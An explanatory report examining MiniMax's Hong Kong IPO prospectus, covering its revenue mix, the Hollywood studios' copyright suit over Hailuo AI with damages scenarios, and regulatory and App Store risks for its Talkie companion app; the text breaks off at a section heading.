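# What MiniMax told investors about copyright suits, its overseas apps and regulation

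## MiniMax's business and its Hong Kong prospectus

MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops large AI models. It earns money through its own apps and by charging developers and businesses to use the models in theirs. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is a former vice president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Liu (2025), in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, dates the company's founding to December 2021.

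MiniMax released its first text model in April 2022. Talkie, an app in which people talk with AI characters, followed in June 2023, and Xingye, its counterpart for mainland China, that September. Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from written prompts, came out in August 2024. The company also has a speech generator (MiniMax Audio), an agent app for tasks such as coding and research (also called MiniMax), and a service for developers and enterprises (the Open Platform). Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, as announced in HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*.

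To sell those shares, MiniMax had to publicly disclose the risks to its business. By then three Hollywood studios were suing it over Hailuo AI, Apple had removed Talkie from its App Store for about two months, and the United States had begun to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

### Two versions of the filing

A company that wants to list in Hong Kong first applies to the stock exchange, which holds a hearing on the application. A company that passes then puts a nearly finished draft of its prospectus online. Liu reports that MiniMax passed its hearing on 17 December 2025 and published this post-hearing document four days later. Because the draft is not yet an offer of shares, MiniMax removed the price, the number of shares and most other references to the offering, and printed a warning on every page that the text was incomplete and could change.

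The final Prospectus, dated 31 December 2025, fills those gaps. MiniMax offered 25,389,220 shares at between HK$151 and HK$165 each. At the top price, the offering was worth HK$4.19 billion, or about US$539 million, according to TMTPost's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Seeks Up to HK$4.19 Billion* (2025). In a notice of the same day, MiniMax told investors to rely solely on the Prospectus, whose online version is identical to the one it registered with Hong Kong's Registrar of Companies. The Prospectus is therefore the version that counts in law. The account of the legal risks here relies on the post-hearing document, published ten days earlier, so it would miss any later changes in wording.

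The cover of MiniMax's prospectus carries the usual notice that the stock exchange, the Securities and Futures Commission (Hong Kong's market regulator) and the Registrar take no responsibility for the contents, so registration is not an endorsement. The company and its directors are responsible, and they can be held liable under Hong Kong law for untrue statements in the prospectus. The sponsors, the banks that bring a company to the exchange and must look into its affairs beforehand, were China International Capital Corporation and UBS. The supporting papers MiniMax listed include an accountant's report from Ernst & Young and a legal opinion from its Chinese lawyers, Jingtian & Gongcheng. The accountant's report covers the historical figures, but not the company's description of what might happen to it next.

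The risk factors, which run to well over forty pages, provide that description. They warn investors and also protect the company, because someone who read about a danger before buying will struggle to argue later that MiniMax hid it. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list nearly every risk but little reason to rank them. At the start of the chapter, MiniMax calls the risks contingencies that may or may not occur and says it cannot give a view on how likely any of them is. It also says it will not update the information after the document's date.

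Investors cannot judge how probable a risk is from its presence in the prospectus or the space MiniMax gave it, but they can check whether any part of it had already happened. Most of the entries are hypothetical, and many end in the same phrase about a material adverse effect on the business. The studios' suit and the App Store removal had already happened, so they deserve more weight than a general warning that users may misuse AI.

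### What "pre-commercial" means

MiniMax could not meet the exchange's ordinary financial tests for a listing, which are based on profit, revenue, cash flow and market value. It listed instead under Chapter 18C of the Listing Rules, which is for what the exchange calls specialist technology companies. Under Chapter 18C, a company is "commercial" if it had revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest audited financial year, and "pre-commercial" otherwise.

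Despite the label, MiniMax had revenue of US$30.5 million in 2024, the last full year before the listing. That is about HK$238 million at the usual rate of about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, around 5% short of the requirement. MiniMax stated in its *Annual Report 2025* that it had since met the requirement, with revenue of US$79.0 million for 2025.

On the cover, MiniMax warned investors that pre-commercial companies such as itself run a higher risk of failing if they cannot raise enough outside funding or generate enough revenue. The company lost US$1.87 billion in 2025. Most of that, US$1.59 billion, was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its preferred shares and other financial liabilities. MiniMax also reported an adjusted loss of US$250.9 million, which excludes this charge, share-based pay and listing costs.

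MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports an adjusted loss of US$293.0 million for the period and a cash balance, including financial investments, of US$1.32 billion. If losses continued at that rate and used up an equal amount of cash, the balance would last a little over two years, or less if MiniMax had to pay a large court award.

### Where the revenue came from

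The potential cost of a legal problem depends first on how much the affected product earns. MiniMax gave investors a breakdown of revenue by product. The figures here are in millions of US dollars, with the share of total revenue in brackets.

| Product | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | 0.76 (21.9%) | 19.46 (63.7%) | 18.75 (35.1%) |
| Hailuo AI | – | 2.35 (7.7%) | 17.46 (32.6%) |
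| MiniMax Audio | – | – | 1.05 (2.0%) |
| MiniMax (agent app) | – | – | 0.76 (1.4%) |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 2.70 (78.1%) | 8.72 (28.6%) | 15.42 (28.9%) |
| Total | 3.46 | 30.52 | 53.44 |

MiniMax earned just over two-thirds of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from its companion apps and its video generator, Hailuo AI, the products with the most specific legal problems. Revenue rose by US$34.0 million from the same period of 2024. Hailuo AI, which had earned nothing in the earlier period, supplied about half of that increase, more than its share of total revenue.

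A legal setback would affect the two businesses differently because they earn their money differently. Talkie and Xingye had about 20 million monthly users on average, and the 1.4 million people who paid spent about US$5.40 each over the nine months. Advertising brought in 60% of the apps' revenue, so a measure that kept people from downloading or opening them would cut income even if no subscriber left. Hailuo AI had about 5.6 million monthly users, and its 311,000 paying users spent some US$56 each. Subscriptions brought in four-fifths of its revenue, so a court order that took the service away from paying customers, or made it much less useful to them, would threaten most of its income.

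MiniMax's exposure is greater because it earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, where foreign courts, foreign regulators and two American app stores can affect its business. *Financial Information*, the chapter of the post-hearing document that discusses the company's accounts, put that share at about 73.1% for the same nine months, or roughly US$39 million. MiniMax reported Talkie and Xingye on one line, though, so the companion business's foreign revenue does not appear separately.

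### The renminbi statements

Two sentences in the risk factors are hard to reconcile with that figure. In a passage on China's currency controls, MiniMax wrote that it receives most user payments in renminbi and, a little further on, that most of its revenue and costs are in renminbi.

MiniMax earned 26.9% of its revenue, or about US$14.4 million, in mainland China. For most of its revenue to be in renminbi, customers elsewhere would also have had to pay nearly a third of their share in renminbi. Talkie subscribers in the United States, for example, seem to have little reason to do that.

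"Payments from users" may mean something narrower than revenue. It could exclude advertising income, which comes from ad platforms. Even if all US$11.2 million of that income was foreign, which is the assumption most favourable to the claim, mainland customers account for at most 34% of the remaining revenue. Excluding developers and enterprises as well, so that "users" means only individuals, could push the mainland share just past half, but only if the mainland's developers, enterprises and advertisers together brought in less than US$1 million.

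The sentence about revenue is even harder to defend. It might be true in an accounting sense if mainland subsidiaries that keep their accounts in renminbi record much of the foreign sales, but MiniMax does not give that explanation. More likely, it is stock wording that would suit a Chinese company with mostly domestic revenue, and someone probably copied it from an earlier listing without checking it against the accounts. The part about costs may well be right, since substantially all of MiniMax's operations are in China.

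The slip matters because the risk factor, as written, draws attention away from a currency risk. Exchange rates have little effect on a company with both revenue and costs in renminbi. But if revenue is mostly in dollars and other foreign currencies while costs are in renminbi, a stronger renminbi reduces the margin. The slip is also a reason to check the chapter's other general statements against the company's numbers where possible.

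### How the mix changed in 2026

The revenue table is now out of date in one important respect. MiniMax's later reports give the following picture, with comparable earlier periods alongside.

| Period | Total revenue (US$ million) | Consumer products | Open Platform and enterprise services | Outside mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30.5 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 69.8% |
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 69.7% | 30.3% | 71.8% |
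| 2025 | 79.0 | 67.2% | 32.8% | 73.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 36.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |

MiniMax's revenue mix for 2025 as a whole was much the same as in the filing, but a shift toward the Open Platform and enterprise services was under way by the fourth quarter. They brought in about 41% of revenue that quarter, based on subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year ones, and nearly two-thirds in the first half of 2026. MiniMax attributes the increase to more paying customers, more calls to its models and quick uptake of its Token Plan. Coding also contributed. MiniMax reported that use under its Coding Plan, measured in tokens (the small units of text AI companies use to meter their models), grew more than tenfold between December 2025 and February 2026.

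Consumer apps make up a smaller share of MiniMax's revenue than they did when investors read the Prospectus, but their revenue doubled from US$21.2 million in the first half of 2025 to US$42.6 million in the first half of 2026. A ban or an injunction would therefore cost MiniMax more in dollars than before. In explaining the rise, MiniMax singled out Hailuo AI and grouped the rest as its other products. The revenue breakdown puts all consumer products on one line, so it doesn't show how the US$42.6 million divides between Talkie and Hailuo AI.

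The foreign share fell because mainland revenue grew more than fivefold, to US$45.7 million, while revenue from the rest of the world more than tripled, to US$70.8 million. The mainland still accounts for under 40% of the total, so the statement that most revenue is in renminbi still lacks support.

MiniMax is still in the video business as it moves towards developers and enterprises. Its Open Platform offers customers video models as well as text and speech models, and shortly after June 2026 the company released a new video model, MiniMax H3, with open weights, so others can download and run it themselves. A dispute about what such a model may generate could therefore affect more of MiniMax's business than the Hailuo AI line in its accounts.

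## The Hollywood copyright suit over Hailuo AI

On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California, accusing it of copying their characters with Hailuo AI. Subsidiaries such as DC Comics and Hanna-Barbera joined the suit, according to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Others Allege Chinese AI Company’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Willful’* (2025). NTD's *Hollywood Studios Sue Chinese AI Company Alleging Copyright Infringement* names the defendants as MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (a Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax) and Nanonoble, a Singapore company. MiniMax's filing lists Nanonoble as a subsidiary that operates the Open Platform and consumer products.

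The studios had already brought two similar cases against Midjourney, an American image generator. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the MiniMax case is unusual because the studios accuse the company of advertising that its product can copy famous characters.

### What the studios allege

The studios allege in their complaint, as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), that a user who asks Hailuo AI for Darth Vader, Batman or the Simpsons gets a high-quality image or video to download. They claim direct infringement, meaning that MiniMax itself copied their work, both when it trained its model and when Hailuo AI produced the characters. They also claim secondary infringement, meaning that MiniMax is liable for its users' copying. Under US law, a company can be liable as a contributor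 if it encourages or assists infringement, and vicariously if it profits from infringement it has the power to stop.

Much of the case concerns MiniMax's marketing. The company sold Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and its adverts on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram showed AI-made versions of the studios' superheroes. It also paid Instagram users to promote the service with such images, according to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Offit Kurman, another law firm, adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorial videos on making clips of the characters, such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

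Before suing, the studios sent MiniMax a letter that documented the copying and demanded that it stop, but MiniMax kept offering the service. Continuing after a detailed warning makes it hard to claim an innocent mistake, and a court can award far more for wilful infringement.

### MiniMax's denial

MiniMax told investors that its directors, after consulting a US litigation adviser, believed the claims were without merit in all material respects. The company "categorically denies" direct infringement, arguing that Hailuo AI only produces outputs in response to users' prompts. On secondary infringement, it says Hailuo AI is a general-purpose tool made for lawful uses and that the company gains no direct financial benefit from any infringement.

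MiniMax's answer on direct infringement relies on the volitional conduct requirement, under which a US court will generally hold a company directly liable only if the company's own act caused the copy. For example, the owner of a photocopier doesn't infringe directly when a customer copies a book. The studios reply that Hailuo AI often adds costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the user never described. If a user types only a character's name and the model supplies everything else, it is harder to argue that the user alone made the copy.

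This defence also doesn't address training, because if MiniMax copied films to build its model, it did so before any user typed a prompt. In the summary and the risk factors, MiniMax describes the direct claim as being about images and videos that Hailuo AI created and displayed. It leaves out the training claim, the adverts and the demand letter, so an investor who read only those chapters would have seen a weaker case than the one the studios brought.

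The sponsors told investors that they had no reasonable basis to disagree with the directors. This adds less support than it might seem to, because the sponsors checked the legal questions largely by interviewing MiniMax's own litigation adviser.

Two pages after its account of the suit, MiniMax says it was not involved in any intellectual property litigation, and had received no infringement claim, "that would have a material adverse effect". This is true only if the quoted phrase applies to the litigation as well as the claims, and only if the directors are right that the suit is immaterial. Yet in the same summary, MiniMax lists infringement claims among its five most significant risks.

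### The court's refusal to dismiss the case

In April 2026, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026), MiniMax contested the court's jurisdiction over the Chinese company, while Nanonoble argued that the studios had no registrations that specifically covered the characters. AI Law Wiki reports that the motion also described MiniMax as a brand name, not a legal entity. Four months earlier, the company had told investors that the complaint was "against our Group".

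On Friday, 22 May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly support a legal claim. The ruling therefore lets the case continue without deciding who is right.

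Loeb & Loeb explain that the studios could base jurisdiction on SXJT's contacts with the United States as a whole, because no single state had general authority over it. SXJT had applied to the US Patent and Trademark Office to register MINIMAX, the brand name that the defendants had offered as a reason to dismiss the case, and the judge found the application enough to keep SXJT in the case for now.

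On the characters, the judge followed *DC Comics v. Towle*, an earlier appeals court decision that copyright in a work also covers its "sufficiently distinctive" elements, such as comic book characters. The studios had identified dozens of characters that met this standard and did not need to register each one separately.

The studios' lawyers produced the evidence on outputs by prompting Hailuo AI. The judge found that their samples plausibly showed that it "readily produces infringing images when prompted", and his order included one of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026). The samples show that the model can produce such images, but not how often customers request them. MiniMax says that the overwhelming majority of outputs have nothing to do with the studios' characters, and that share could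 still matter when a court decides on a remedy.

The judge also let the training claim proceed. The defendants had not based their motions on fair use, the exception that AI companies usually invoke for training, so they can still raise it.

The judge based the secondary infringement ruling on the defendants' advertising, finding that they had plausibly induced infringement by using the characters to show what Hailuo AI could do. This reasoning fits *Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court had decided two months earlier, in March 2026. In that case, about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music, the Court held that a service provider is a contributory infringer only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff must show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, not merely that it knew some customers infringed.

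*Cox* helps MiniMax against the claim as the company described it to investors, that it "knew or should have known" what users could make. It also supports the argument that Hailuo AI is a general-purpose tool. But it offers MiniMax little protection, because the company put Spider-Man in its own adverts. The Court's ruling also did not cover vicarious liability, where the dispute is about whether the characters attract paying customers. MiniMax denies that they do, but will have to explain why it chose them for its marketing.

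### The US$75 million worst case

MiniMax told investors that it could lose at most US$75 million in damages, because the studios attached about 500 registrations for films and television programmes to their complaint and asked for up to US$150,000 per infringed work.

A court can award up to US$150,000 per work for wilful infringement and between US$750 and US$30,000 per work in ordinary cases. MiniMax left the ordinary range out of its calculation. The table applies all three rates to 500 works and compares the totals with MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 and with the net proceeds it expected from the offering, about US$490 million according to *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025).

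| Award per work | Total | Share of nine-month revenue | Share of Hailuo AI's nine-month revenue | Share of expected net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US$750 (ordinary minimum) | US$375,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| US$30,000 (ordinary maximum) | US$15 million | 28% | 86% | 3% |
| US$150,000 (wilful maximum) | US$75 million | 140% | 429% | 15% |

The possible damages vary widely, depending mostly on whether MiniMax acted wilfully. The studios would receive most of what Hailuo AI earned in nine months at the ordinary maximum, and more than four times as much at the maximum for wilful infringement.

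The number of works is also in dispute. MiniMax's directors expect a court to count far fewer than 500, because US law awards damages per work, not per registration, and the same characters recur across many films without new protectable expression. If a court counted only 100 works, it could award at most US$15 million, even for wilful infringement. But separate films are usually separate works, and the federal appeals court that covers California has allowed a separate award for each episode of a television series.

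The directors called the chance of the studios winning in full, with maximum damages, "extremely remote". A maximum award on each of 500 works would be extraordinary, but the directors' argument about wilfulness has looked weaker since May 2026. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026), Blumenfeld wrote that the studios plausibly allege "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement.

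MiniMax could afford US$75 million. In the Prospectus, it put the sum at about 4.9% of its available financial resources, including the expected proceeds, and predicted that the share would fall as the case continued and the company grew. So far the share has risen slightly, to 5.7% of the US$1.32 billion that MiniMax held at the end of June 2026. The sum equals about a month and a half of adjusted losses at the rate of the first half of the year.

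### Costs beyond the US$75 million

MiniMax's worst case also includes an injunction, but the company did not estimate what one would cost. Claims Journal's *Disney, Universal, Warner Bros Discovery Sue MiniMax for Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports that the studios want the court to stop the infringement and bar MiniMax from offering Hailuo AI without appropriate copyright protections. Such an order could mean anything from a filter on certain characters to a shutdown in the United States until MiniMax had a filter that satisfied the court.

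MiniMax considers serious disruption unlikely. It argues that a preliminary injunction requires a strong showing of urgency and irreparable harm, and that courts in comparable technology cases prefer narrow orders about particular outputs. The urgency argument applies only to orders before trial, so for a final judgment MiniMax has to rely on the courts' preference for narrow orders.

MiniMax also says that the studios' characters don't significantly drive Hailuo AI's use or revenue, so blocking them would have little effect on the business. The sponsors tested this claim by reviewing monthly user numbers from June to November 2025 and checks of Hailuo AI's outputs, but MiniMax's summary doesn't give the results. If the claim is right, a filter would reduce the legal risk with little harm to the business, so it is odd that the company had not satisfied the studios with one before they sued.

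The studios could choose actual damages and MiniMax's profits from the infringement instead of statutory damages. Those profits are unlikely to exceed US$75 million on the figures in the filing, since Hailuo AI's entire revenue up to September 2025 was US$19.8 million, though the total grows for as long as the service runs. To claim profits, the studios would only have to prove the revenue connected with the infringement. MiniMax would then have to prove its costs and how much of that revenue came from something other than the infringement.

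Retraining could be a larger expense. In the risk factors, MiniMax says a court might require it to remove infringing data and retrain its models, which it calls difficult and expensive, but it gives no estimate. It spent US$180.3 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, much of it on computing for training. A new video model would cost only part of that, since the total also covers text and speech models. Even a modest share, though, would be comparable to the damages at the ordinary maximum.

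The US$75 million excludes MiniMax's own legal fees and those of the studios, which have asked the court to make MiniMax pay theirs. It covers only the works in the original complaint. MiniMax acknowledges that the studios may add claims and that other companies may sue. Each further 100 works could add as much as US$15 million at the rate for wilful infringement. Business customers who used its models might also ask MiniMax to cover their losses if someone sued them. MiniMax has no litigation insurance, so it would have to pay for all of this itself.

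### Training data, user uploads and safe harbour

MiniMax's general warnings about copyright are directly relevant to the suit because the company concedes that its training data may include text, video, images and audio for which it does not have every necessary consent. This is not an admission that it used the studios' films, and MiniMax adds that the law on training is still developing. The company does not tell investors, even roughly, how much of the data is unlicensed or how much it could replace.

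Users also create risk because they can upload pictures and other material for the models to work from. They agree not to spread infringing content, but MiniMax says it generally cannot check who owns what they upload. A copyright owner who can't find the user may sue MiniMax instead, and the user may not have the money to reimburse MiniMax.

Under China's Civil Code, a network service that fails to act promptly after a rights holder's notice shares liability with the user for the additional harm. If it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing, it shares liability for the infringement itself. Rules from the Supreme People's Court treat a service as a contributory infringer if it knows or should know that a user is infringing and either fails to delete or block the material or provides technical support. China's measures on generative AI add a duty to respect intellectual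 property in training.

MiniMax blocks blacklisted users and takes down infringing material when notified. It hopes this will qualify it for the safe harbour that protects services from liability for what users post. It warns that a court may find these measures insufficient, in which case it could be jointly liable with its users and might have to adopt costlier rules that make its products less attractive.

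The protection is especially doubtful for a video generator, because safe harbours were developed for sites that store or link to files supplied by users. When someone types "Darth Vader" into Hailuo AI, the service produces the video. MiniMax's hope of safe harbour therefore depends on much the same premise as its defence against the studios' direct claim, that the user makes the video. If a court rejected that premise, MiniMax could lose both protections.

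### Licensing deals between studios and AI companies

MiniMax also warned investors about recent licensing deals between rights holders and generative AI companies, without naming any. It was probably referring to Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced on 11 December 2025, ten days before MiniMax published its post-hearing document. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest US$1 billion in OpenAI.

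Such deals threaten MiniMax in three ways. A competitor with a licence can offer the characters legally, while MiniMax may fail to find a partner. MiniMax says in the filing that the holder of an exclusive licence may also be able to sue infringers itself. Studios that sell licences to AI companies can also cite the fees they lose when another company uses the characters for free.

The Disney deal fell through within months, when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora and Disney's investment did not go ahead. That removes one potential licensee, but the studios can enforce their copyrights without a licensing partner.

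### Collecting a US judgment

Winning in California would not by itself get the studios paid. MiniMax warns its shareholders that China has no treaty with most countries on recognising court judgments. A Chinese court can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment it finds contrary to the basic principles of Chinese law, sovereignty, security or the public interest. Because substantially all of MiniMax's operations are in China, the studios would face the same obstacles as shareholders who sued it. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but a large award set above the studios' actual losses would be harder to enforce.

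The studios would have a better chance of enforcing a judgment in Singapore. Its courts can treat a final foreign money judgment as a debt if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant by Singapore's standards. A defendant that argues the merits of the case generally gives the court that jurisdiction, and Nanonoble's reported argument was about the copyright in the characters, not the California court's authority over it. Nanonoble could still object that damages at the wilful rate are a penalty, which Singapore's courts might decline to enforce. The studios would also need to find enough assets there, and MiniMax's list of subsidiaries doesn't show how much money Nanonoble holds.

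The studios might be able to collect a judgment without leaving the United States. MiniMax sells subscriptions through app stores and outside payment companies, and a US court could order those within its jurisdiction to hand over money they owe MiniMax. An injunction could also be effective, since Apple and Google would be unlikely to keep distributing an app in defiance of a federal court. MiniMax could avoid these measures by leaving the American market, but it would lose its revenue there.

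The studios may find it harder to reach the cash from the share offering. The listed company, MiniMax Group Inc., is a Cayman Islands holding company, legally separate from SXJT and Nanonoble. If the court accepts that the defendant called "MiniMax" is only a brand, the studios would have to bring the parent into the case, or persuade a court to disregard the separation, to claim the parent's own money.

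## Talkie and the risks of selling companion apps abroad

Talkie users create AI characters or choose existing ones, then talk with them by text or voice. Many characters are romantic. Talkie and Xingye both run on M2-her, a language model MiniMax designed for natural, personalised conversation. MiniMax reported that the model ranked first in a test of dialogues 100 turns long.

SUBSUP, a Singapore subsidiary, operates Talkie, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The app is especially popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico, according to Sensor Tower figures in ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* (2026).

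### Why downloads and daily use matter

Talkie and Xingye had about 20 million monthly users and 1.39 million paying users. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps earned US$18.75 million in revenue, including US$11.2 million from advertising. The table breaks down this revenue by source, in millions of US dollars.

| Source | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 14.60 (75%) | 11.19 (60%) |
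| Subscriptions | 3.96 (20%) | 6.60 (35%) |
| In-app purchases | 0.90 (5%) | 0.96 (5%) |
| Total | 19.46 | 18.75 |

MiniMax earns advertising revenue mainly when a user views or clicks an ad. Over the nine months this came to about 56 cents per monthly user, or six cents a month, so the apps need a very large audience that opens them often. Subscribers pay in advance and get no refund, so MiniMax keeps their money even if they lose interest, while users who only see ads bring in nothing after they leave.

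Most people who try the apps stop using them. By the end of September 2025, the apps had reached 147 million devices and web accounts, about seven times the number active in an average month. MiniMax therefore needs a steady flow of new downloads just to keep its audience the same size.

### The first App Store removal

In mid-December 2024, Apple removed a version of Talkie from its App Store in "certain jurisdictions". MiniMax did not tell investors which ones, but Chen reports in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* that they included the United States. People there who had already installed Talkie could still use it, and it remained on Google Play. An updated version returned to the App Store in mid-February 2025.

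MiniMax told investors that average daily downloads fell by about 16,800 from their earlier level. Over the two-month removal, that is roughly one million lost downloads. Talkie and Xingye gained 85.6 million new users in 2024, or about 234,000 a day, so the daily loss equals about 7% of that rate. The total loss equals 1.2% of the new users gained in 2024, or 2% of the 51.0 million gained in the first nine months of 2025, but the daily comparison is fairer because the removal lasted only two months.

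Even the daily comparison is rough, because MiniMax counts new users as newly activated devices and new web accounts, not downloads, and the total includes Xingye, which the removal did not affect. The company also didn't say how many downloads Talkie had been getting from Apple, so investors could not tell whether the app lost a small part of its iPhone growth or nearly all of it.

MiniMax gave no figure for lost revenue either. Over the nine months, the two apps earned about 94 cents per monthly user from all sources. At that rate, a million more users would have brought in less than US$1 million even if they had all stayed. American iPhone users are probably worth more than average to advertisers, but the direct loss was still small.

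The apps did lose momentum around this time, although MiniMax reported that average monthly users rose from 14.7 million in 2024 to 20.1 million in the first nine months of 2025. Its figures for the first nine months and the whole of 2024 imply that the average had already reached about 21.6 million in the last quarter of that year, so the audience then shrank by about 7%. New users fell from 30.5 million in that quarter to an average of 17 million a quarter over the next three quarters, and advertising revenue fell from US$4.7 million to an average of US$3.7 million a quarter.

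The removal can explain only a small part of such a large drop. MiniMax also cut its selling and distribution expenses by 40% in 2025, mostly by spending less on promotion, and that cut probably had a greater effect. Advertisers also tend to pay more before Christmas.

### Why Apple removed the app

MiniMax told investors that Apple had not specified why it removed Talkie and that, to the best of the company's knowledge, the removal was "not due to any product default or illegality". Chen reported that Talkie's team blamed "technical reasons" at the time and promised users a quick fix. If Apple gave no reason, it is unclear how the team knew the problem was technical. MiniMax's denial also does not rule out a breach of Apple's content rules, which need not be illegal.

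Some signs suggest that content or safety was the problem, though they do not establish why Apple acted. While the app was unavailable, MiniMax changed its features to "enhance its risk management and user experience". The company also mentions the removal in its warning about harm to users, right after saying that such harm could lead platforms to take apps down.

Talkie returned as Talkie Lab, according to *Talkie AI Lawsuits for Child & Teen Harm*, a page the American law firm Gibbs Mura uses to find clients. The App Store's *Talkie Lab* listing opens by describing an "AI Playground" for trying models from MiniMax and DeepSeek and making audio and images. A parent who read only that opening would not learn that this was a companion app. When MiniMax described the episode to investors, it mentioned an updated app but not the new name.

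### What MiniMax said about harm to users

MiniMax warned investors that "adverse user behaviours and misuse" of its products could promote self-harm, suicide or violence, or create undue emotional dependence, particularly among minors and other vulnerable people. It said this could cost the company money in two ways.

App stores and regulators might respond with takedowns, suspensions or compulsory age checks, which would reduce the number of users and the revenue from them. Users or their families might also sue. MiniMax listed several possible claims:

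- negligence, for failing to take reasonable care
- wrongful death, which relatives can bring after a user dies
- product liability, for a defective design
- failure to warn of a danger
- breach of consumer-protection law

MiniMax added that even a claim it defeated could be expensive, damage its reputation and force it to spend more on safety. It noted that other AI companies had faced suits over self-harm and suicide, but named no such suit against itself.

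The warning focuses too much on misuse, because a person can become dependent on a companion app by using it as its maker intended. In the same filing, MiniMax promotes Talkie's characters as "emotionally responsive". IANS reports that, according to company documents, people use Talkie and Xingye for an average of more than 70 minutes a day. Long sessions help advertising revenue, so protecting users by shortening sessions could reduce income.

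The passage on self-harm and dependence also leaves out sexual conversations with children. Elsewhere in the risk factors, MiniMax describes obscene material as something its users might generate or post, but on Talkie the company's own model writes the characters' messages.

### The second App Store removal

In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie again, this time worldwide, citing sexual content. ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, had already asked Apple for comment on a joint investigation. Parents in Australia and the United States had told the reporters about sexually inappropriate and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters.

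Between 17 and 18 November, Talkie disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that had carried it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*. Copies already on iPhones kept working, and the app remained available on the web and on Google Play, where it has had more than 50 million downloads. MiniMax had told investors that if it lost an important channel, it would turn to others. Those channels should soften the loss, but Google could remove Talkie too.

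This removal is more serious than the first because it covers every country and Apple has given a reason. To get the app reinstated, MiniMax will probably have to convince Apple that it has fixed the problem. Stricter filters could make the app less attractive to adults who use it for romance.

The parents' accounts show that the conversations happened, but not how common they are. *The Washington Post* also tested several companion apps and found that Talkie's characters would engage in sexually suggestive role-play, according to Gibbs Mura. The firm has an interest in finding claimants, and it doesn't say in its summary whether the testers posed as minors.

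### Talkie's age limits

ChinaTechNews reports that Talkie bars people under 14 or under 16 from signing up, depending on the country, but users state their own age. Gibbs Mura says visitors to the website can see suggestive characters before entering an age.

ChinaTechNews and IANS reported that both app stores listed Talkie as suitable only for adults. Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found that Google Play in the United States still rated it "Teen" on 28 November. Google's ratings vary by country, so the reports may not conflict. But wherever the adult rating applies, MiniMax's rules admit teenagers to an app rated unsuitable for them. That would make it harder for MiniMax to blame an injury to a 15-year-old on misuse.

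### Companion-chatbot laws abroad

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, including foreign companies. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line.

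The law adds duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors. At least every three hours, the app must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Talkie accepts users from the age of 14, so when a minor enters their true age, MiniMax knows they are a minor and the duties apply. The duties may not apply if a child lies about their age, although a court could still treat weak age checks as negligence.

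People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out that this private right of action lets them sue without waiting for a regulator. If 10,000 users each proved one violation, they would receive at least US$10 million, more than half of what Talkie and Xingye earned in the first nine months of 2025.

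New York also requires companion apps to have a procedure for users at risk of self-harm and to remind people that they are talking to an AI. Its attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to US$15,000 a day. Mills also lists a Connecticut law, SB 5, among the new limits on companion apps. According to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026), California and New York enacted further child-safety laws on AI in October 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act now requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

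MiniMax warned investors in general terms about civil claims and tighter rules. In its passage on harm to users, it did not mention SB 243, which California's governor had signed in October 2025, more than two months before the post-hearing document. It also did not estimate the cost of compliance.

### Lawsuits and pressure on the app stores

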